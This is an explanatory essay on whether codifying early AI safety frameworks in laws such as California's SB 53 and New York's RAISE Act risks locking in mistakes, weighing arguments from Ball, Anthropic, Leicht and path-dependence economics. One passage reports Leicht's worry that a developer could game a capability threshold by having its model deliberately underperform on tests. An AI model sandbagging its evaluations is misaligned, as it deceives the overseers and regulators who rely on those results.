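# Whether fears of premature lock-in of AI safety frameworks are overstated

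## What safety frameworks are and what lock-in would mean

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its most capable ("frontier") models for, and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months. These were all voluntary, but California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the European Union, following an official code that includes having a framework is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Some people fear that this happened too early, and that lawmakers have fixed a first draft in place. Whether that fear is overstated depends on what a framework contains,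 which parts of it the laws took over, and what "fixed" means.

### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists nine recurring elements, and six of the companies include all nine.

| Element | What it means | Frameworks that have it, of 12 |
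|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the trained model itself | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures that stop users from drawing on a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building the model | 8 |
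| Full elicitation | Testing that tries not to underestimate what a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the company runs its tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside the company and from outside | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the framework | 12 |

Biological weapons show how the parts fit together. Every company on METR's list except Cohere names biological weapons, alone or together with chemical weapons, as a risk. OpenAI sets a "High" threshold, which a model reaches if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The company tests its models against this threshold and commits not to release a model that reaches it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous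 new agent, and safeguards must then be in place while OpenAI is still building the model. Many frameworks repeat this pattern for cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

The safeguards are mostly of two kinds. Some limit what users can extract from a model, such as Anthropic's filters on its models' inputs and outputs. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without filters.

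Companies fill in this outline differently. Cohere's list of risks includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they give it more flexibility when the science is young. The counts can also go out of date. Anthropic is one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause. Still, all twelve companies reserved the right to change their frameworks, and most gave some account of how they would do it.

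### Why its authors called it a test bed

The idea came from METR, which was called ARC Evals in 2023. Its original proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), presented company policies as something developers could adopt quickly and as a "testbed" for later rules. METR envisaged more than one developer adopting a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, while the developers learned from running their own tests. Eventually several companies would have policies that had held up in practice, and regulators could draw on those policies and on the people who had carried them out.

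METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies had set for themselves, so it did not want regulators simply to copy those standards. After readers worried that the proposal might be seen as an alternative to regulation, METR edited it in October 2023 to rule that out, "now or in the future".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told governments much the same thing in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he called such policies a "prototype" for regulation and said he did not want Anthropic's to be "literally written into laws". He described it as a first attempt that was "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways". He hoped companies would refine the idea while governments built testing and auditing regimes from the best elements of each policy.

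So the people who designed the frameworks expected to make mistakes, and planned a period for correcting them before legislation, or at least alongside it.

### How the design passed into law

Companies took their first joint step on safety frameworks in May 2024, when sixteen signed voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text kept by the AI-law archive AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would explain changes publicly.

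The European Union followed with its 2024 AI Act, which puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice on how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can prove compliance in other ways. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them a year later. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework for managing systemic risks, the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

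California followed on 29 September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Such a company must publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can sue a company for violations, including failure to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

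New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the Californian law after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul required for her approval. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main differences are that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, and lets that department write further regulations. Fines for repeat violations go up to $3 million.

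Lawmakers settled on this design partly because tougher ones failed. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. By then Illinois had approved a similar bill, SB 315, that also requires third-party evaluations. CSIS also sees published safety frameworks as part of an emerging consensus across US states and the EU, and as a likely part of any federal law.

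The laws mostly adopted the form of safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. No legislature copied Anthropic's policy into law, which is roughly what Amodei had asked for. But the statutes do assume that a developer will write its own framework, organise it around dangerous capabilities and publish it, and legislators passed them before the trial of this approach was over. Five months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high.

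### Codification, path dependence and lock-in

Codification means writing a practice that began as voluntary into a statute, regulation, official code or technical standard. SB 53 is a clear example. In findings reproduced by AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators noted that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. They then made the practice compulsory. A company can rewrite its policy in a week and a legislature cannot, so codification makes a practice harder to change, though not impossible.

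Path dependence means that a present outcome depends on earlier choices or accidents, whether or not the outcome is bad. Economists distinguish degrees of it by how avoidable a bad outcome was. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a figure of 10^26 operations as a trigger for reporting duties. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but laws in California and New York still use the figure. Someone starting afresh might have picked another figure or another kind of trigger, but that alone does not make 10^26 a mistake.

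A rule is locked in when it persists after people know of a better, feasible one, because changing it is too burdensome or somebody blocks the change. Suppose developers learned to build equally dangerous models with far less computation, and experts agreed on a workable trigger that would cover those models. If the legislatures still could not replace the 10^26 threshold, it would be locked in.

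Much of the disagreement about AI rules comes from running together three situations that look alike from a distance:

- **A rule lasts because it is good.** Eleven of the twelve companies promise to protect their model weights from theft, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they do it. If that duty is still on the books in twenty years, the likeliest reason is that stealing a dangerous model is still a bad thing.
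- **A rule lasts although a better one is known.** This is lock-in proper. To show it, a critic has to name the better rule and explain what stands in its way; the age of the old rule proves nothing.
- **A rule changes often but keeps its basic design.** Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, going by Anthropic's (2026) own list and the later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company rewrote thresholds, safeguards and commitments along the way, and the result is still a document that the developer writes about itself.

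Both sides can cite constant revision of this last kind as evidence. It will reassure people who worry about particular thresholds, but those who think developers should not be writing their own rules will see the same mistake in all nine editions.

### The question of speed

No rule about AI will stay right for long, and some of today's rules are surely mistaken already. It is therefore more useful to ask whether mistaken rules can be corrected as fast as AI makes rules out of date than to ask whether today's rules are mistaken.

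A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the comparison matters more than either speed alone. Suppose a rule fits the technology for 12 months after its adoption, and that noticing the problem and fixing it then takes another 18. The rule is out of date for 18 months in every 30, or 60 percent of the time. Cut the correction time to 3 months and the share falls to 20 percent. In general, if a rule stays apt for *T* months and correction takes *C*, it is out of date for a fraction *C*/(*T* + *C*) of its life. (How much harm it does in that time is a separate matter. A slightly stale reporting deadline is a nuisance; a test that misses a dangerous model could be a catastrophe.)

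*T* may well be short. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026, according to Anthropic, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. *C* includes the time it takes to discover a problem, which can be long. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to determine how much its models help with biology, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before the results are available.

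There is also no single *C*, because different people control different parts of the system. A company can revise its own framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes and justifies the change. New York's Department of Financial Services can amend its regulations after public notice and comment. Only California's legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, including the 10^26 figure, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. An estimate based only on company policies will therefore be much more optimistic than one based only on statutes.

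There are three competing views on whether fears of lock-in are overstated. The first is that governments are writing an early and untested design into law, and that it will be hard to correct once companies and officials have built their routines around it. The second is that the fear is overstated, because companies and legislatures have so far changed their frameworks and laws often and quickly. The third is that instability is the larger danger in the United States, because policy there reverses so often that neither companies nor officials can rely on it.

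## The case that early AI safety rules will stick

Most of the people who warn about lock-in accept that AI could do harm. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 percent. Anthropic, in the same 2024 letters that warned about lock-in, said AI might soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks. Those who warn about lock-in argue that detailed rules written now will probably be wrong, because nobody yet knows what shape advanced AI will take, and that wrong rules will be hard to get rid of. They have much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

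### Ball on governing an unknown technology

In 2025, Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that "regulation invites path dependency". He had recently left the White House for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Ball's first example was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He worries about a future in which a company like OpenAI is worth $50 trillion and ordinary people have little power against it. That outcome is less likely if many people can build and run strong models, and he thinks regulation could do real harm to open models. But he allows that open models might be "terrible". He does not know whether AI companies will resemble utilities or Standard Oil, and he does not want the law to settle such questions by accident.

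Ball's other example was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job as a person does, which today's models lack. A future model might have to operate a construction machine that it never encountered in training. Engineers might make this possible by giving the model an enormous working memory, perhaps 50 million tokens (fragments of words). He thinks the governance of such a model would not be very different from today's. Alternatively, engineers might find an algorithm that lets the model change its own weights as it works. The model would then keep changing after release, and a framework built around tests before release would miss whatever it learned afterward.

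Ball is willing to take small steps now but not large ones. He fears that a large early step would lock us into "some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the future its supporters wanted to avoid. He would bet his own money on his forecasts, but 60 or 70 percent confidence is not enough for him to recommend policies that affect many people. He also expects AI to change how government works, which makes him reluctant to rely on ageing institutions to govern it.

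Ball supports acting early in some cases. Quantum computers will be able to break much of today's encryption, and he approves of the government setting standards for replacements before such computers exist. That threat is close to a mathematical certainty, and the remedy is clear. He puts some work on biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class, but not the governance of AI systems as a whole.

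### Why he opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53

Ball began writing against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, almost as soon as its text appeared in February 2024. Amendments softened his opposition, but he remained moderately opposed. He was less sure than the bill's supporters about what the catastrophic risks were, thought its liability provisions were premature, and disliked its compute threshold, which SB 53 kept.

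While the bill was pending, Ball argued for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that anyone who thinks waiting is too dangerous has to believe three things: that models will leap from doing little harm to enabling catastrophe, that nobody will control those models properly, and that policymakers will stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months this takes. He found the leap believable and the rest unlikely. Governments had taken sweeping control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and he noted that the Defense Production Act would let the federal government seize everything a frontier lab owned. He also argued that evidence of real danger would lead to a better bill, and probably a federal one.

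Then some evidence arrived. About a month after the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was within sight. He had also reached a better understanding with the people behind SB 1047. In 2025 he supported SB 53, which he regards as an incremental step that did not need a great public fight. He thinks the delay cost little, since no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. (A quiet year is weak evidence, though. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, the year would still very probably have been quiet.)

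His two arguments are in tension. His case for waiting assumes that governments can react within weeks, but his fear of lock-in assumes that they cannot correct a mistake. Both can be true if governments add rules much faster than they remove them. The fear of lock-in depends on that asymmetry, which needs its own evidence.

### Rules that aim at a moving target

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI share Ball's fear of early prescription but not his confidence that governments can react in time. They see a real possibility that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years, and they are deeply uncertain about what it will be able to do. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later by recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing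 and information-sharing, and designing flexible legal powers. This work takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will start too late.

The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock would spend an almost unlimited amount on this preparation, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of being useless, because the cost would fall on taxpayers and barely affect innovation.

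Winter and Bullock want to delay prescriptive rules partly because regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", so changing course can be difficult and costly. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US government tried to regulate home taping early. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better.

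The example is good evidence that legislators predict technology badly, but much weaker evidence that rules stick, because an obsolete law that hardly affects anyone does little harm by staying on the books. Nuclear power, which Winter and Bullock also mention, is a closer example of lock-in. They write that regulatory barriers have kept it from being cost-effective, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. But only a history of those barriers could show what kept them in place.

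Winter and Bullock are also not warning against the laws now in force. They cite the transparency laws of California and New York, and similar duties in the EU's Code of Practice, as signs that the kind of policy they favour is politically realistic.

In July 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gave a more recent example of lawmakers missing their target. He writes in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU's AI Act first concentrated on finished products built with AI. General-purpose models then became the centre of the field, so lawmakers added late provisions for them, including thresholds for training compute. Developers next found that they could improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Training thresholds don't measure this, which required further adjustments in the Code of Practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same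 problem.

Leicht considers two ways of writing rules that could survive such shifts. One is to regulate things that matter whatever the technology looks like, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing. He supports all of these but thinks them too small for the problem. The other is to pass a conditional rule now, which takes effect only when a model reaches some measurable level. He expects this to work badly because a vague condition leaves companies unsure whether the rule applies to them, while a developer could game a precise one by having its model deliberately underperform on the test.

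This second objection also applies to safety frameworks, because a capability threshold is a conditional rule. Anthropic faced roughly the measurement problem that Leicht describes when its models passed its biology tests but the results did not settle whether the models were dangerous.

Leicht concludes that comprehensive regulation could "calcify misguided barriers" and waste political capital. He still opposed the moratorium, because governments might need to act urgently at any time. His European example shows that AI rules go out of date quickly, but it does not show that outdated rules stay in place, because the drafters kept adjusting their text.

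### Anthropic's objection to SB 1047

Anthropic had published the first safety framework, so it had the most practical experience. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of a California Assembly committee, it declined to support SB 1047 unless legislators amended the bill (Anthropic, 2024). The bill required large developers to write safety and security protocols, which Anthropic considered broadly similar to the companies' own frameworks. But it also required testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and required developers to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. The state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

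Anthropic replied that nobody knew enough to enforce such standards. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting and refining its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet the first product launch under it revealed many ambiguities. The company called such protocols "wet clay" and warned that overly prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices for the long term.

Anthropic proposed instead that companies be required to publish a protocol, but that the state not dictate what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state's role would mostly be to punish companies that published nothing or misrepresented what they were doing. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic also wanted companies to have 15 days rather than 72 hours to report an incident.

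The legislature adopted many of these changes and rejected many others. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and includes the 15-day deadline it had wanted.

Anthropic is an interested party, since a law that lets developers choose their own standards is convenient for developers. Its evidence still deserves some weight, because the company was admitting to legislators, against its own interest, that a policy it was proud of had proved unclear the first time anyone used it.

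### What would hold a bad rule in place

Ball, Leicht and Anthropic make a good case that detailed early rules will often be wrong. Showing that wrong rules will also last requires explaining what would stop a legislature from fixing them. Economists such as Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubt that avoidable mistakes often persist, would want evidence for that explanation. Of the five usual explanations, only copying between jurisdictions has a documented record for AI safety rules, and that record shows that rules spread but not that they become impossible to undo.

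The first explanation is the cost of compliance. A company that has hired staff and built reporting systems around one rule has to pay again when a better rule replaces it. It may also be happy for newcomers to face the same costs it did. This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, and it is probably weak for today's laws. Anthropic told Newsom that companies like itself could feasibly comply with even the amended SB 1047, which would have required more than SB 53 does. Switching costs would matter much more under a licensing system, or under a rule that required expensive facilities of a particular design.

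Rules also create groups that profit from them. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, and the Illinois bill does something similar. Auditors who earn their living from these audits will have a reason to defend the requirement, whether or not it makes anyone safer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball imagines a more extreme case in which AI does most intellectual work but a few people grow rich by owning chokepoints, such as lawyers whom the rules still require to appear in court. This is plausible, but in AI safety it is still a prediction.

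The evidence of copying is clearer. SB 1047 took the 10^26 figure from Biden's order, state law later adopted it, and New York took much of its act from California's. Each copy adds another legislature that has to act before a mistake is corrected everywhere. It is less clear whether copying slows correction overall, because legislatures can copy a repair as easily as a mistake.

Legislative time is scarce, too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, remarked that people tend to put rules in place "and then often turn away" without adjusting them. Leicht's account of political incentives helps explain why. Politicians want to show voters that they have dealt with a worry, and updating an old definition wins little attention. In 2024 Anthropic doubted that Congress would pass even a first law on catastrophic risk in time. California's yearly recommendations for updating SB 53 should make problems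 easier to notice, but the legislature does not have to take them up. Nobody in this debate has measured how much neglect delays corrections to AI rules.

The last explanation is that officials do not want to be seen loosening safety rules. If an official relaxes a rule and a disaster follows, people know whom to blame, but few notice when a needless rule prevents a useful product. This would lead officials to add rules quickly and remove them slowly, as Ball's argument requires. This explanation also lacks evidence from AI policy, and President Trump's prompt revocation of Biden's order is a counterexample. A new president can gain by undoing a rival's rule, so the reluctance may be strongest among officials who would have to loosen their own rules.

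In 2024, Anthropic proposed a change to SB 1047 that would have eased this last problem. A state agency could have raised the bill's compute threshold after public notice and comment, releasing models from the law without a vote of the legislature. But the agency could not have lowered the threshold, so only the legislature could have brought smaller but dangerous models under the law.

### "When" and "what"

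The fear of regulating too soon is hard to reconcile with the belief that very powerful AI is only a few years away. Adam Scholl made this objection in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. In an exchange in *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, he asked when would be a good time to lock in regulation. He doubted that rules modelled on Anthropic's policy would help at all, but he thought calling them premature was in tension with what Anthropic was doing and predicting. The company was trying to automate AI research as soon as possible, and Amodei expected systems at the fourth of its safety levels between 2025 and 2028. If those dates are right, there may be very little time in which regulation would be neither too early nor too late.

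Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who is on Anthropic's technical staff and writes in a personal capacity, replied that it made little sense to him to ask "when" independently of "what". He had publicly supported SB 1047. Given the current science, he tended to favour laws that require a framework or assign liability, and to oppose laws that specify exact tests. He would support those too if the science improved enough for exact tests to make people safer.

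Someone can consistently want a law today and fear one that freezes today's tests. But objections to what a law says can also become a permanent excuse, since one can always imagine a better bill. The legal scholar Peter Salib complained of this pattern in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (June 2025). He described writers who agree that AI could soon kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted rules are necessary, but who then oppose the targeted bill in front of them. Ball and Anthropic have a partial defence, because both supported SB 53.

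Uncertainty can also be a reason to start early. In his conversation with Ball, Wiblin suggested that a government could pass rules a little before it needs them, see how they work and improve them each year, much as a software company does with a product. There will be no moment when the uncertainty clears, so waiting for one gains nothing. This approach works only if the government does improve the rules each year, which people who fear lock-in doubt.

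Light rules can stick as well. Anthropic conceded in August 2024 that if the law required only openness, companies could adopt "very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It therefore wanted stronger incentives too, such as liability for catastrophes. A company that benefits from writing its own standards has good reason to defend that freedom later, and a busy legislature may neglect a weak law just as it may neglect a clumsy one. Some critics of safety frameworks fear lasting weak rules more than overly prescriptive ones. They think a law built on frameworks lets companies proceed until somebody proves danger, when companies should have to prove safety first.

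In the same letter, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three. The danger could therefore arrive a year or more before the detailed rules. The two-to-three-year window opened in August 2026. A passage from Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, quoted on the forum Hacker News, calls for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. But if Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests is typical, the time for exact tests may be arriving before the tests are good enough to write into law.

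## The case that the fear is overstated

No single author makes the whole sceptical case. The theory comes from Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), an economics paper that discusses products such as video recorders but not AI. The practical part comes from recent writers on AI law, who argue that early rules give lawmakers something to learn from and that waiting also does harm. The combined argument is that early rules will often be wrong, as Ball and others say, but that a mistake is a serious problem only if people could have avoided it or could now fix it with reasonable effort, which nobody has yet shown for an AI safety rule.

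### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis were answering Brian Arthur, an economist who had argued that small early accidents can lead a market to settle on the wrong technology. In Arthur's example, two technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A but only 4 from technology B, so they pick A, and everyone after them does the same. After 90 adoptions, A gives the next person 19, while B would have given 31 if the earlier adopters had chosen it. Nobody wants to switch first, because a lone user of B still gets only 4.

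Liebowitz and Margolis objected that this leaves out what people do to escape such traps. If a company owns B, it can sell to early adopters below cost and recover the money later. Arthur's payoffs for 100 adopters add up to 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B, so B's owner can afford to outbid A's. (They give 2,090 for B, apparently because they counted eleven groups of ten adopters, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion.) Buyers can also look ahead and choose the product they expect others to choose. A bad technology can win and stay only if somebody knows that a better one exists but nobody can find a way to profit from knowing it, which they thought would be rare.

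They also complained that economists used "path dependence" for three different claims. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Someone who happens to part his hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People may regret the result and find it hard to change. Third-degree path dependence is avoidable, because a better arrangement was, or still is, within reach and people knew enough to choose it but did not.

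Only third-degree path dependence is an error in the sense that matters for policy, because only in that case could anyone have done better. Liebowitz and Margolis thought the milder claims gave the strong one undeserved credibility. Almost everyone agrees that history matters, and it is easy to go from there to believing that history has left us with a foolish choice.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI laws. New York borrowed from California's act, but until someone produces a better text, this is only first-degree path dependence, meaning that an earlier choice shaped a later one without leading to a worse result.

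### Typewriters and video recorders

Arthur had suggested that if Sony's Betamax really was better than VHS, as many people believed, the market chose wrongly when VHS won. Liebowitz and Margolis went through the history. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that lasted an hour. It had the American market almost to itself for two years, until RCA brought VHS to shops there in the summer of 1977. VHS used a larger cassette, and RCA's machine could record for four hours, enough for a football game. Zenith priced its Betamax machine at $996, just under RCA's $1,000, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979 VHS led by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

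The Betamax picture was not clearly better, either. *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS in two tests and Betamax in one, and found no difference in a fourth. If this account is right, buyers were not locked in, because they abandoned an established format for one that suited them better.

The economic historian Puffert, who surveyed the dispute, agrees that VHS was not an inferior product. But he adds that Arthur never claimed the market's choice could have been remedied. He also cites research by Cusumano and colleagues showing that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it, so a bandwagon effect can help a good product too.

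The keyboard dispute is less clear-cut. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout, which dates from the 1870s, won largely because the first schools to teach touch-typing happened to teach it. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. David repeated a claim that August Dvorak's 1930s layout was so much faster that retraining a typist paid for itself in ten days.

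Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that they traced most of the claims for Dvorak's keyboard layout to Dvorak himself. He even supervised the US Navy study usually cited as proof, which they judged "transparently rigged" in his favour. According to Puffert, the studies they preferred put the layout's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent. Puffert accepts that switching would not be worth the cost, but he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY became the standard.

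So QWERTY looks like a modest case of second-degree path dependence. It is probably a little worse than the alternative, but nobody in the 1870s could have compared it with a layout from the 1930s, and leaving it alone is sensible. Neither product shows people stuck with a bad choice they could profitably have changed. But two consumer products cannot show that such traps are rare in general, let alone in law.

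### The remediability test

Liebowitz and Margolis took their standard of proof from the economist Oliver Williamson. He argued that critics of an existing arrangement should compare it with a feasible alternative, not an ideal one, and show that switching would bring a net gain after counting every cost of the change, including the cost of administering it. Williamson called this condition "remediability". On this view, an imperfect arrangement is not a mistake if fixing it would cost more than keeping it.

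To see how the test works, suppose a state requires ten large AI developers to file a monthly report listing the computing clusters on which they train their models. Officials hope to use the reports to spot dangerous projects early. The reports cost the companies a total of $4 million a year. After two years, developers have spread their training over so many sites that the lists are useless to officials. The law expires five years after that, so keeping it until then would waste $20 million, ignoring interest.

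Repeal has costs too. Other laws and contracts refer to the reports, the state has built a database around them, and lawyers will have to rewrite all of this. Repeal passes the test if

yearly loss × years remaining > one-time cost of switching.

The rows of the table differ in the switching cost and in what lawmakers knew when they adopted the rule. The first row is a comparison case in which the report stays useful.

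| Case | What lawmakers knew at adoption | Loss over five years | Cost of switching | Net gain from switching | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal formats | A quarterly report would work just as well as a monthly one | $0 | $5 million | −$5 million | First |
| Expensive surprise | Nobody could tell that the report would become useless | $20 million | $30 million | −$10 million | Second |
| Cheap repair | Nobody could tell that the report would become useless | $20 million | $5 million | +$15 million | Third, if lawmakers learn this and still keep the rule |
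| Ignored warning | A trial had already shown that the report was useless | $20 million | $30 million | −$10 million | Third, because lawmakers could have avoided the mistake |

In the "expensive surprise", the state wastes $4 million a year by keeping the rule and is still right to keep it. The usual definition of lock-in would cover this case, but Liebowitz and Margolis would say that keeping the rule is the best choice left if changing it really costs too much.

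The "ignored warning" is a blunder, but reversing it at this point would gain nothing. It may be a good reason to vote out the people responsible. A legislature can usefully act now only on the "cheap repair".

Someone who alleges lock-in in AI law therefore has to name a better rule, say what blocks it, show when people knew it was better, and estimate both the yearly loss and the cost of switching. The warnings from Ball and from Winter and Bullock do not meet this standard, and could hardly have done so, because they are forecasts about rules that mostly do not exist yet.

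The test is also much easier to apply to a useless rule than to a weak one. Suppose a required safety evaluation misses some dangerous models, and a better one would reduce the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Keeping the weak evaluation then costs an expected $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years, so replacing it for $20 million is worthwhile. If the reduction is only 0.01 percentage points, the expected five-year loss is $5 million and the replacement is not worthwhile. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. Companies can add up what they spend on paperwork, though, so a strict demand for proof will tend to make lax rules harder to replace than burdensome ones.

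### What early rules can teach

The sceptics' practical argument is that lawmakers learn by making rules. The hypothetical report cost $8 million before it became useless. If that experience stopped Congress from requiring the same report from 100 companies, at $400,000 each, it would save $40 million a year.

CSIS describes the American states as test beds in this sense and argues that their experience should inform federal law. Illinois requires outside evaluation of frontier models, while California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. In a few years, officials could compare what Illinois's evaluators caught with what developers elsewhere caught on their own, which would be impossible if every state had waited.

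So far, though, most of the experiments that CSIS describes ended before a law took effect. None of the newer state bills kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Californian legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. We can learn from this what a legislature will pass when companies object, but not whether either measure would prevent a disaster, because neither came into force.

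Jurisdictions may also be trying fewer different rules, and comparing them teaches very little if they all use the same one. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards it once it existed. A bipartisan draft federal law that two members of Congress released in June 2026 uses the same main elements and would block state laws on AI development for three years.

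The agreement among these texts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the governments did not reach it independently. Many of the same companies, experts and campaign groups helped to shape the texts. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice.

Sceptics can reply that states can copy one another's laws without getting stuck with the earliest version. Liebowitz and Margolis cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on how American states adopted laws for limited liability companies. The laws became more alike, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. AI law fits this pattern to some extent, since SB 1047 came first but SB 53 became the model. CSIS's "lock-in effect" is thus good evidence that bills converge, but to establish an avoidable mistake,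 somebody would also have to show that the states had passed over a better design.

Salib also argued against waiting for a better law when he defended an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act against critics who preferred a uniform federal law. He conceded that their complaints had some merit. The bill used vague words such as "appropriate", and the state's attorney general would have limited resources to enforce it. But he said all laws have such faults to some degree. He thought it made sense to reject the bill only if the critics could describe a better one and had reason to believe that Congress would offer it.

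This is close to Williamson's standard, although Salib does not use the economists' terms. A federal law that Congress will not pass is not a feasible alternative to a state law that a governor can sign. In June 2025, Salib saw little prospect of federal action on safety, and noted that language models had gone from useless curiosities to elite programmers in only four years. A year later, Congress had a discussion draft but had not passed a statute.

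Salib also thought early law could remain flexible. The bill let companies choose their own safeguards, and he thought broad standards had advantages where nobody yet knows the best precautions. A duty to take "appropriate" safeguards can become stricter over time without amendment. And if bad state laws multiplied, Congress could still override them.

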